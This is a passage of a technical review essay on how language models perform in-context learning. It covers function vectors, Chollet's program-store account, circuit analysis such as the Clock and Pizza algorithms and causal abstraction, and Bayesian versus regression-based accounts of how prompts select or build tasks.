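This conflicts less with Todd and colleagues' findings than it seems to. The detailed analysis used film reviews, which the model had to label "positive" or "negative". In the equation, the change Wθ is the same for every review, so it can't determine which label is right. It raises the scores of both labels above those of other words, and the model has to process the review to choose between them. A task with hundreds of possible answers, like naming capitals, leaves much more to that processing. The vector's effect can therefore be linear even if the model's computation on the query is non-linear.

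Yang and colleagues also applied the vector for one true-or-false task to six other tasks. It scored 46.2% on another true-or-false task and between 0% and 1.3% on the rest. Much of what the trained vector encodes is evidently the set of permitted answers. Training also finds the vector that works best, whether or not the model would produce a similar one from examples. These results are therefore better evidence of what the later layers can respond to than of how examples affect the model.

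### Tasks that don't fit in one vector

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a class of simple tasks that a model can perform from examples but that a task vector can't represent. This suggests that a function vector is not a complete program. They propose that a task vector acts like a single example, formed by blending the examples in the original prompt.

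They derived this from a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. Such a model can use an example with input x₁ and output y₁ to build a matrix W = y₁x₁ᵀ, which it applies to a new input x:

Wx = y₁(x₁·x)

The quantity in brackets is a single number, so every output is a multiple of y₁. Blending many examples into one pair doesn't remove this limit. Suppose the task must turn x into y and also y into x. Both outputs are multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = cy, and therefore x = c²x. The only solutions are c = 1, which leaves each input unchanged, and c = −1, which changes its sign.

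Dong and colleagues tested this in a real model by combining tasks with their inverses. A prompt might be "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". The table lists Llama 7B's accuracy when given either ten examples or a task vector from ten examples.

| Task | Vector, first direction | Vector, reverse direction | Vector, both directions mixed | Examples, both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
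| Lower case and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

On the mixed letter task, the model usually produced the right letter when given the vector, but the letter's case was almost random. When the examples were in the prompt, the model also got the case right, so the examples must contribute something that this single vector doesn't contain.

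Opposites were an exception. That task also runs in both directions, but the vector scored 0.73 on it, against 0.83 with examples. Dong and colleagues match this to the case c = −1, which would require a word's vector to be roughly the negative of its opposite's. On the selection view, the model may instead have one learned computation that covers both directions for opposites, but separate ones for capitalizing and lowercasing a letter. A blended vector would then select both case computations at once. The paper's accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

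A task vector is also only roughly equivalent to a single example. In Llama 13B, a task vector with no examples did about as well as one example on factual tasks (68.8% against 69.5%) but much better on tasks such as changing a word's grammatical form (85.2% against 56.2%). A blend of many examples seems to specify a task more clearly than a single example does.

Function vectors work less well for tasks that depend on the structure of the input. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors for two tasks on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". The vectors for finding the negating word, "not", reached accuracies of up to about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. The vectors for finding the words it applies to, "call customer service often", worked at most half the time and sometimes never,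 even though the models had handled all the sentences correctly when given ten examples. The longer answer may be part of the difficulty, but GPT-J's vector also had little effect when the model had to give only the last word of that phrase.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, worked out what a fixed vector misses. They split each attention head's output u at a given position into two parts:

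u = wu′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it couldn't attend to the examples, w is the share of its attention that remains on other tokens, and b is what it copies from the examples. The equation is exact because a head's output is a weighted average, and the examples account for part of the weight. A function vector captures something like b, which is the same for every query. It leaves out the multiplication of u′ by w, whose effect varies with the query because u′ does.

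Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over sample prompts and applied the averages to runs without examples, at every layer and throughout the prompt and the answer. The difference was largest for reversing sequences and for removing duplicates from them. The table shows accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0% on all three tasks without help.

| Method | Upper case | Reverse | Remove duplicates |
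|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examples in the prompt | 100.0 | 48.4 | 37.5 |
| Task vector | 88.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Function vector | 50.8 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Averages of w and b, many positions | 100.0 | 51.6 | 28.1 |

Function vectors did much better on removing duplicates in the larger of the two Qwen3 models, reaching 57.0% accuracy compared with 76.6% with examples, so the failure isn't universal. Position seems to matter at least as much as the multiplication. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on reversal fell from 39.1% to 8.6% when the researchers stopped intervening at the tokens of the sequence itself, while accuracy on translation and upper case didn't change. A signal near the end of the prompt is enough for simple tasks, but for reversal the examples also change how the model processes the sequence.

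### One task, several vectors

If a model has a single representation for each task, it should use that representation however a user requests the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared prompts that gave examples with prompts that gave instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". They extracted vectors from the instructions using the same procedure as for examples, but with irrelevant text in place of shuffled examples. In the best models, adding these instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

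The two methods mostly identified different heads. Of the top 20 for each, only 7 were the same in the Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. Adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger signal, but the two vectors may also carry different information.

Davidson and colleagues also took instruction vectors from models further trained to follow instructions and added them to the base versions. Three of the base models did nearly as well as the further-trained models given the same vectors. These three already had the weights needed for the tasks and lacked only an effective signal, as expected if the vector selects a computation. The transfer had little effect or was slightly harmful in the Llama 3.2 models.

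Changing the format of the examples has an even larger effect on the vector. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, including opposites and plurals, from open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. Most of each vector therefore reflected the format, and only a small part distinguished one relation from another.

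The consequences show in prompts that mix examples of opposites with translations into French. For one prompt ending in "salty →", the model gave the start of the French word "salé" a higher probability than "sweet", which got 2%. The opposites vector taken from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French questions instead raised the probabilities of "su" and "dou", which begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", both meaning sweet. The one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format begin with a bracket.

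This limits the earlier finding that function vectors are robust. Todd and colleagues varied the labels and separators around the examples in 20 ways. On prompts without examples, GPT-J still averaged 40.0% accuracy with the vector added, compared with 6.2% without it. But none of those variations changed the form of the answer, as multiple choice does.

Opiełka and colleagues did find a more abstract representation. They looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts show the same relation, regardless of format, and summed those outputs into "concept vectors". On the "salty" prompt, concept vectors from all three formats raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points. But they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they can only strengthen a task that is already present. In all four models, the top five heads for concept vectors and the top five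 for function vectors had no heads in common. The model thus represents "opposite" in a fairly general way, but that representation isn't what normally makes it produce an opposite. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation before the function-vector heads act on it, or belong to a backup circuit.

### What this changes in Chollet's picture

The experiments support Chollet's division of a prompt into a key and an input, at least for short, familiar tasks. Researchers can take the vector that specifies the task from one prompt and apply it to the input in another, and the model then performs that task on the new input. The experiments also suggest why wording matters so much, since two prompts that request the same task can produce quite different vectors.

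A function vector is a single internal vector, not a vector program, which turns internal vectors into other vectors. It has an effect only because later layers respond to it, and those layers' weights contain the procedure and the facts. Attention heads compute the function vector anew from each prompt rather than retrieving a stored copy, and the result includes the language and layout of the answer as well as the task.

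The comparison with a database also suggests that the model retrieves a program once and then runs it on its inputs. This fits the capitals and translation tasks reasonably well but fits reversal poorly, because in reversal the examples influence the model at many positions while it reads the input and writes the answer. We also can't infer how many programs the model has from finding near-perpendicular vectors for the same relation. The vectors could be several addresses for one shared computation, or they could select separate computations that give the same answers. To find out, researchers would have to trace which later heads and MLP layers each vector makes the model use.

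## Whether the accounts conflict and whether either can be shown wrong

Chollet could call a function vector a program key, while a circuits researcher could describe the attention heads that produce it and the layers that respond to it. Both might accept every measurement Todd and colleagues made in GPT-J, so it isn't clear that they disagree about anything.

### Three levels of description

David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply them to language models:

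- **Computational:** what problem the system solves, and what the ideal solution would be.
- **Algorithmic:** which representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution.
- **Implementation:** how the weights and units carry out those steps.

These levels correspond fairly closely to function, algorithm and mechanism, but the computational level also covers the pressures that shaped the system. For example, when GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and only 17% if it was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30. The gap can be explained without describing any head or layer, because 30 is probably more common in text and the model was trained to predict text.

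On this scheme, the two accounts seem to describe different levels. A vector program is a function, and Chollet leaves open which algorithm computes it. Ku and colleagues place circuits, including induction heads, at the implementation level. Holtzman and Tan (2025) likewise argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that experiments with prompts are best for finding out what a model can do, while studying its internals is best for finding out how the weights do it. They compare the two methods to behavioural psychology and neuroscience.

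The division isn't quite so neat, because the description of an induction head includes a procedure (find the earlier occurrence, then copy what followed it) and so belongs to the algorithmic level as well. A trained network also doesn't come with an algorithmic level already marked out. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that, without some interpretation of the network, one can only call its vectors the representations and its entire computation the algorithm. That description fits every network, so it doesn't explain how any particular one works.

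### "Fetched" and "assembled"

Chollet also makes a claim about procedure when he writes that a model will "fetch the program that your prompt points to". If so, the weights already held the procedure for the whole task before the prompt arrived. If the model instead assembles a program, the weights held only the pieces, and the prompt determined how they fitted together. Both processes could give the same answers, so the disagreement is at the algorithmic level, where evidence about circuits is relevant.

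The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to assemble the answer from two pieces, going through Texas, alongside a stored shortcut from Dallas to Austin. But someone who thinks the model fetches stored programs could reply that "capital of the state containing X" is a single program, with the state as one of its intermediate values. The two sides can't resolve this until they agree on what counts as one program.

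A model's correct answers alone don't support either account. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) say that a mechanistic explanation has to identify a system's parts, how they affect each other, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. They warn against the "Re-description Fallacy", which is treating a restatement of what a model does, such as "it predicts the next token", as if it settled which causes are at work. Saying that a model wrote like Shakespeare because it ran its Shakespeare program has the same fault, unless someone can identify the program without relying on the writing it is supposed to explain.

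*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the philosopher Carl Craver's related distinction between phenomenal and explanatory models. A phenomenal model can describe and predict behaviour very well without explaining it. By that standard, Chollet's essay offers a phenomenal model. Function vectors provide part of an explanation, because researchers can find them inside the network and move them from one prompt to another.

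### What would count against the program-store account

Chollet writes that a model contains "millions" of programs, that they are not a discrete set, and that a prompt is an address in an "infinite ocean" of them. A rule for when two nearby locations hold the same program could reconcile these statements, but he doesn't give one. One prompt format for translating French scored far higher than another on GPT-3. Without such a rule, it is unclear whether the model ran one program badly and then well, or ran two different programs. Chollet's remarks about rewording suggest two, which would mean that every wording has its own program.

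The claim that a prompt selects a program then can't be false. Split any prompt into a key k and an input x. If f is the function that the model computes, one can always write

f(k, x) = g_k(x)

and call g_k "the program that k selects". This equation also holds for a pocket calculator, with "+" as the key, and for a system that invents a new procedure every time. The claim needs restrictions before it rules anything out. For example, one could require that the key be a single vector which researchers can take from one set of prompts and use with new inputs. The function-vector experiments tested roughly this version. It did well on capitals and badly on reversing a sequence, so it is a claim that evidence can count against.

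The "interpolation" account is similarly hard to show wrong, because Chollet uses it to explain both generalisation and hallucination, so it fits both right and wrong answers. If a model succeeds at an unfamiliar task, a defender can always say that the training data must have covered similar tasks well, and outsiders usually can't check. The account becomes testable if someone chooses a measure of distance from the training data in advance and states which tasks are too far away for the model to solve.

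Chollet's claim about the Caesar cipher comes close to such a test, because common and rare shifts require the same steps. Holtzman and Tan cite a 2024 study which found that models handled the shifts people often use online (1, 3 and 13) far better than others. This fits Chollet's claim, and the opposite result would have counted against it. However, it doesn't favour stored programs in particular, because Ku and colleagues' explanation for the counting errors predicts the same pattern from next-token training alone. Their explanation also predicts that accuracy should depend on the probability of the answer. GPT-4 did decode 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Chollet's account doesn't obviously predict this difference, since the cipher program would be the same in both cases.

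Chollet presents the comparison as one mental model among several and advises readers to keep a variety of them in mind, so he could say that all this asks too much of it. That is a fair defence of his advice about prompting, where a mental model only has to be useful. It doesn't cover his firmer statements about which tasks models cannot do, because anyone can check those against what models later do.

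### How much the circuits leave out

Claims about individual circuits are much easier to refute than the broad claim that people can understand a network through its circuits. If suppressing the Texas features had left Haiku's answer unchanged, that would have been evidence against the claim that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step. Failing to find a circuit would not refute the broad claim, because the tools might just be poor.

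Coverage is therefore important. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these successes, they say, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their cases existence proofs and a biased sample. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work. This makes it less likely that the graphs are an artefact of one team's methods, but it doesn't explain how the model handles the other three-quarters of prompts.

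Some of the supporting experiments are also weaker than they look, because part of the test can't fail. When the researchers change a feature, they hold activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, so the direct effects within those layers match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which could have contradicted the graph.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) approach coverage differently in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. Their method estimates a part of the network, of a chosen size, that approximates the full model's output. This can indicate how much of the network a given output needs, but we can know that without understanding any of the parts.

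### Two algorithms for one task

Even if a network gets every sum right and researchers find its numbers arranged on a circle, this doesn't establish which algorithm it uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the Clock, the angle-adding algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found. The other had attention fixed at a constant value and used a different algorithm, which Zhong and Liu's team named the Pizza.

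The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 2 and 3, 12 and 5, and 10 and 7 all add up to 5 o'clock. Their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, and the midpoints of pairs with a different total lie on a different line. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. This fails for numbers opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals are different.

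The scores for a possible answer c show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. So if the network uses the Pizza algorithm, its score for the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are, and it did. When the researchers left the network only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero at particular distances between the numbers. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because each circle fails at different distances.

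This counts against the hope that similar networks will always learn the same circuits for the same task. The result is still encouraging because the two hypotheses made different predictions and the data distinguished between them.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, the sets are usually only approximate. They found the pattern in transformers and in MLP-only networks, with one to four layers.

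An algorithm can also be described in more detail. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues had checked what the MLP layer outputs for every possible input, but not how it computes those outputs. Two networks can therefore count as having the same algorithm or different ones, depending on how detailed the description is. Whether something counts as "fetched" or "assembled" might also depend on the level of detail.

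### Many circuits that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation even when the level of detail is fixed. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

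The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving roughly 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

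Two explanations can both be true if they concern different behaviours or levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore counted explanations as incompatible only if they had the same aim and simplified the network in the same way, but proposed different algorithms or locations. Most of the explanations they found were incompatible. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

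It's unclear how much of this applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so very different circuits can easily produce the same outputs for all of them. A language model has to handle far more inputs with the same weights, which should rule out many interpretations. Several working circuits also don't necessarily contradict each other, because a network can contain backup circuits, as Hochman and colleagues found for most of the facts they studied. Conflicting interpretations of a single circuit are harder to reconcile, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show that it does.

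### A perfect match with an untrained network

A common way to test a proposed algorithm is to intervene on it and on the network in the same way and compare the results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory behind this test, says that interpretability must avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that such a story can pass the test.

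They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step. It checks whether the giver is the person named first or second, then outputs the other one. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network and train a reversible map φ that translates its vector h into a new list of numbers. Reserve some of these numbers for the intermediate step.
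2. Run the network on the sentence about Juana and Kristi, and on another sentence in which the *first* person named is the giver. Translate both vectors.
3. Copy the reserved numbers from the second sentence into the first. Translate the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
4. Do the same to the algorithm. It now takes the giver to be Juana, the first person named, and so it outputs "Kristi". The network passes if it outputs "Kristi" too.

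The score is the percentage of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Training adjusts φ to raise this score but does not change the network's weights.

If φ can be any reversible function, the test is almost worthless. Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect φ then exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Each layer must keep different inputs distinct. For every possible output, each layer must have some vector that leads to it. The network must have enough room for the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task. The second and third conditions explain most of the result. Since the vector still identifies the sentence, φ rather than the network can in effect compute the algorithm's answer. φ can then produce a vector that makes the rest of the network output that answer.

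The experiments, unlike the proof, included networks that couldn't do the task. With a flexible φ, language models with random weights scored 100%. Pythia-410M began to learn the task only at about training step 3,000, but its score was still nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. A translation without limits can fit anything, which is much the same fault as in writing f(k, x) as g_k(x).

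One reply is to restrict φ to linear maps, as most researchers already do. In Pythia-410M, linear maps scored well only once the model had learned the task. But the restriction assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, which may be false. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

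The other check seems more promising. The flexible map failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. A map that captured a general "who is the giver" signal should have worked with any names. Passing this check doesn't prove that a map is right, but the check does rule out the map that fitted a random network.

### Unreliable features

Many circuits in language models are built from the features that sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries provide, and these have problems of their own. Barez and colleagues list several:

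- Some features are dead, meaning that they never become active.
- Some duplicate each other.
- A broad feature can split into several narrow ones.
- A narrow feature can absorb cases from a broad one. For example, a feature for American cities might stay silent on "Dallas" because a separate Dallas feature covers it.
- Training the same dictionary again from a different random start can produce different features.

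The last problem is the most serious for claims about what a model stores. If a feature appears in one dictionary but not in another, it may be a product of the dictionary's training rather than a unit of the model. Holtzman and Tan go further and call sparse autoencoders unreliable, though they cite this evidence while arguing for prompting as an alternative. An unstable dictionary can still be useful if interventions on its features change the model as predicted. The Texas experiment requires only that those directions have the effect the researchers expected, even if other dictionaries don't contain the same Texas feature.

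### Standards for a mechanistic claim

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate mechanistic claims on five dimensions and report every result, not just the favourable ones. They complain that published work often relies on selected examples, omits simple baselines and favours persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores given to components match what happens when researchers change those components? |
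| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for, and on how many inputs? |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed, different settings or a paraphrased prompt? |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? |
| Human interpretability | Do people understand or predict the model better with the explanation? |

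Causal validity has simple formulas. If S is the proposed circuit and "overwriting" means replacing activations with reference values, then

necessity = 1 − (performance with S overwritten) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with everything except S overwritten) / (normal performance)

The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, which includes all the MLP layers, scores about 0.96 for sufficiency. In the XOR network, all 85 circuits are sufficient, but many would probably score badly on necessity, because overwriting one could leave another intact. Measuring both sufficiency and necessity is therefore stricter than the test that all 85 passed, but it can't show which of several interpretations of the same neurons is correct.

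Shared benchmarks help with baselines and selective reporting because everyone has to use the same tasks. Barez and colleagues mention MIB, which tests methods for finding circuits and causal variables, and RAVEL, which swaps activations to check whether a method has correctly located a feature. SAEBench tests whether sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations accurately and whether they are useful for practical tasks. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is demanding to apply in full and that its pass marks may be arbitrary.

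A less strict reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. Perhaps an account of a language model only needs to help people predict and control it. But by this standard, the program-store account would also be acceptable wherever it helps people write better prompts, and we still wouldn't know whether a model fetched its procedure or assembled it.

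The two accounts can at least be compared on usefulness. For the human side of their framework, Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more accurately people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs when they have the explanation. Gao and colleagues' description of a bracket-averaging circuit would probably score higher on this measure than the general remark that closing a list is a common task, because they used the circuit to predict errors on long nested lists.

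## Whether a prompt selects a stored function or builds a new one

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave a testable mathematical version of the claim that a prompt selects a stored function. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, they proposed that a model in effect infers which of its learned tasks the prompt comes from, then continues the text accordingly.

### Selection as Bayesian inference

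On this account, a prediction is an average over the learned tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

P(output | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the weight P(task | prompt) is proportional to the task's probability before the prompt times the probability of the prompt under that task.

Suppose a model has learned only two tasks, giving synonyms and giving antonyms. Synonyms are more common in its training text, so the synonym task starts with a probability of 0.8 and the antonym task with 0.2. The prompt then lists pairs such as "hot → cold". Each pair is nine times more likely under the antonym task, so it multiplies the odds of that task by nine. The last column is based on a model that would continue "old →" with "young" 90% of the time if the antonym task had a probability of 1, and 2% of the time if the synonym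 task did.

| Examples in prompt | Odds of antonym to synonym | Probability of antonym task | Probability of "young" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 20.25 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 182.25 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The model gets much better at antonyms without learning anything about them. It also follows that if a task's probability starts at zero, it stays at zero no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

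Xie and colleagues had to account for the fact that prompts don't look like training text. A biography might go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but a prompt that lists people and their nationalities jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They proved that the model's prediction still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more evidence about the task than the unnatural transitions between examples take away. They assumed that the model had already learned the prompt's task.

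Xie and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial text generated from five "concepts", each with its own rules for which token follows which. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the prompts used five new concepts. This failure is expected if a prompt selects a stored function, but five concepts are very few to learn from.

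### Prompts with wrong labels

If examples only identify the task, errors in them should often do little harm. A list of film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" is recognisably about sentiment even if many of the labels are wrong. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the right labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. So the models did use the examples, but mainly as information about what the inputs and possible answers looked like.

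Random labels are a mild test, though, because about half of them are still correct when there are only two options. Several of the models also scored close to chance on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so their scores could not fall much. Some effects were larger than the averages, including a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models don't learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up which inputs go with which labels, but that they do if learning includes adapting to the format and the range of answers.

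Reversing every label in the prompt is a harder test, because the examples then contradict what the model learned in training. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, scored answers against the true labels, so a model that always followed the reversed examples would score 0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it usually gave the reversed label. The GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. Small models mostly gave the same answers they would have given without the reversal.

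Training on instructions had a mixed effect. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% with reversed labels, but the versions trained to follow instructions never fell below guessing. Wei and colleagues found that these versions were better than the originals at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". A model can therefore learn a mapping from the prompt and still rely on what it learned in training when the two conflict. Evidence from *symbol tuning*, which further trains a model on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, supports this. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that the method restored the ability to follow reversed labels, although the extra training included none.

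*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models' answers matched the reversed labels about 52% of the time on two sets of film reviews, roughly what guessing would give. The paper puts more emphasis on a second result, that no answer matched both the true label and the reversed one, but this result is guaranteed when there are only two labels.

### Recognising a task and learning one

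In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) treat selection and learning as two abilities that a model can have at once. They call the first task recognition, which means identifying a familiar task from how the inputs and labels look, and the second task learning, which means picking up a new mapping from the input-label pairs. They measured recognition by giving the examples random labels. To measure learning, they used labels such as numbers or letters, reassigned them at random for every prompt, and left out any description of the task.

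Across 16 datasets, recognition was about as good in small models as in large ones, and more examples didn't improve it. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing. Learning improved with both model size and the number of examples. With only 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with natural ones. Min and colleagues had run most of their experiments on models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, which helps explain why they saw so little learning.

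The largest GPT-3 model could learn that "1" means a positive review, but Wei and colleagues couldn't get it to reliably call a positive review "negative". Tests with reversed labels tend to understate what a model can learn, because the model must also override the labels' usual meanings.

However, selection can also explain all of this. "Sort these texts into two groups and use whatever names the examples use" and "say the opposite" might themselves be stored tasks. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the prompt to concepts from training. Tests on commercial models can't rule this out, because nobody can list the tasks those models have already learned.

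### How many tasks a model has to see

Researchers who train small models can draw up that list themselves. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used tasks of the form

y = w·x + noise

where x and w are lists of eight numbers. Each task has its own w. The prompt gives up to 16 pairs of x and y, and the transformer has to predict y for a new x. The researchers fixed the number of different w's in the training data and then tested the model on w's that it had never seen.

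A model could solve this in two ways. If it has memorised the training tasks w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, it can weight each by its probability p given the prompt:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + …

This is Bayesian selection, and no method does better on the training tasks. But the estimate is always an average of stored w's, so it does badly if the true w is far from all of them. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that calculates ŵ directly from the pairs in the prompt:

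ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the x's in the prompt, y is the list of their answers, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the size of the noise. The formula contains no stored tasks, so it works equally well on new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising method and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training data for the same tasks brought the model closer to the memorising method, while above it, more data brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though that gave a higher error on the training tasks. They call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because the model no longer behaves as if the training tasks were the only possible ones. The threshold rose with model size and fell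 with stronger weight decay.

This result shows that a transformer can compute a mapping that its weights don't contain. It also explains why Xie and colleagues saw no such ability with five concepts. Its implications for Chollet's view are less clear. The weights do contain a general procedure for finding w, which he could call a single stored program that takes the examples as part of its input. Every test task was also a linear regression with eight unknowns, so success on new ones counts as local generalisation by his definition. The experiment rules out the idea that the model stores each mapping separately, but not the idea that it stores procedures.

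### When models switch strategy

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a trade-off between error and complexity to explain why the general method appears even though memorising gives a lower error on the training tasks. In one of the paper's three test cases, the model sees a series of coloured balls drawn from one urn and has to predict the next colour. A memorising model works out which training urn the balls came from, while a generalising model counts the colours and adds one to each count so that no colour gets a probability of zero. If there are four colours and three of the first six balls are red, the generalising model gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(6 + 4) = 0.4.

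Their formula for which strategy a model follows is

log (weight on memorising / weight on generalising) = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − C

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's error is on the training tasks, and C is how much more complex that strategy is. The researchers estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs and measuring the file size. The constants γ and α, and a third inside C, come from fitting the formula to trained models.

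Early in training N is small, so the model uses the simpler, general strategy. As N grows, the first term overtakes the second, and the model starts to memorise and loses its ability on new tasks. More training tasks lengthen the list and reduce the advantage of memorising, so the switch comes later. With these three fitted constants, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well, with an R² of 0.97 for regression. It is also consistent with the finding that models with wider MLP layers memorise more.

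Wurgaft and colleagues found that longer training on the urn task slowly moved the model towards memorising, even when there were many tasks. This conflicts with one of Raventós and colleagues' findings, and means the apparent threshold could partly reflect when the researchers stopped training.

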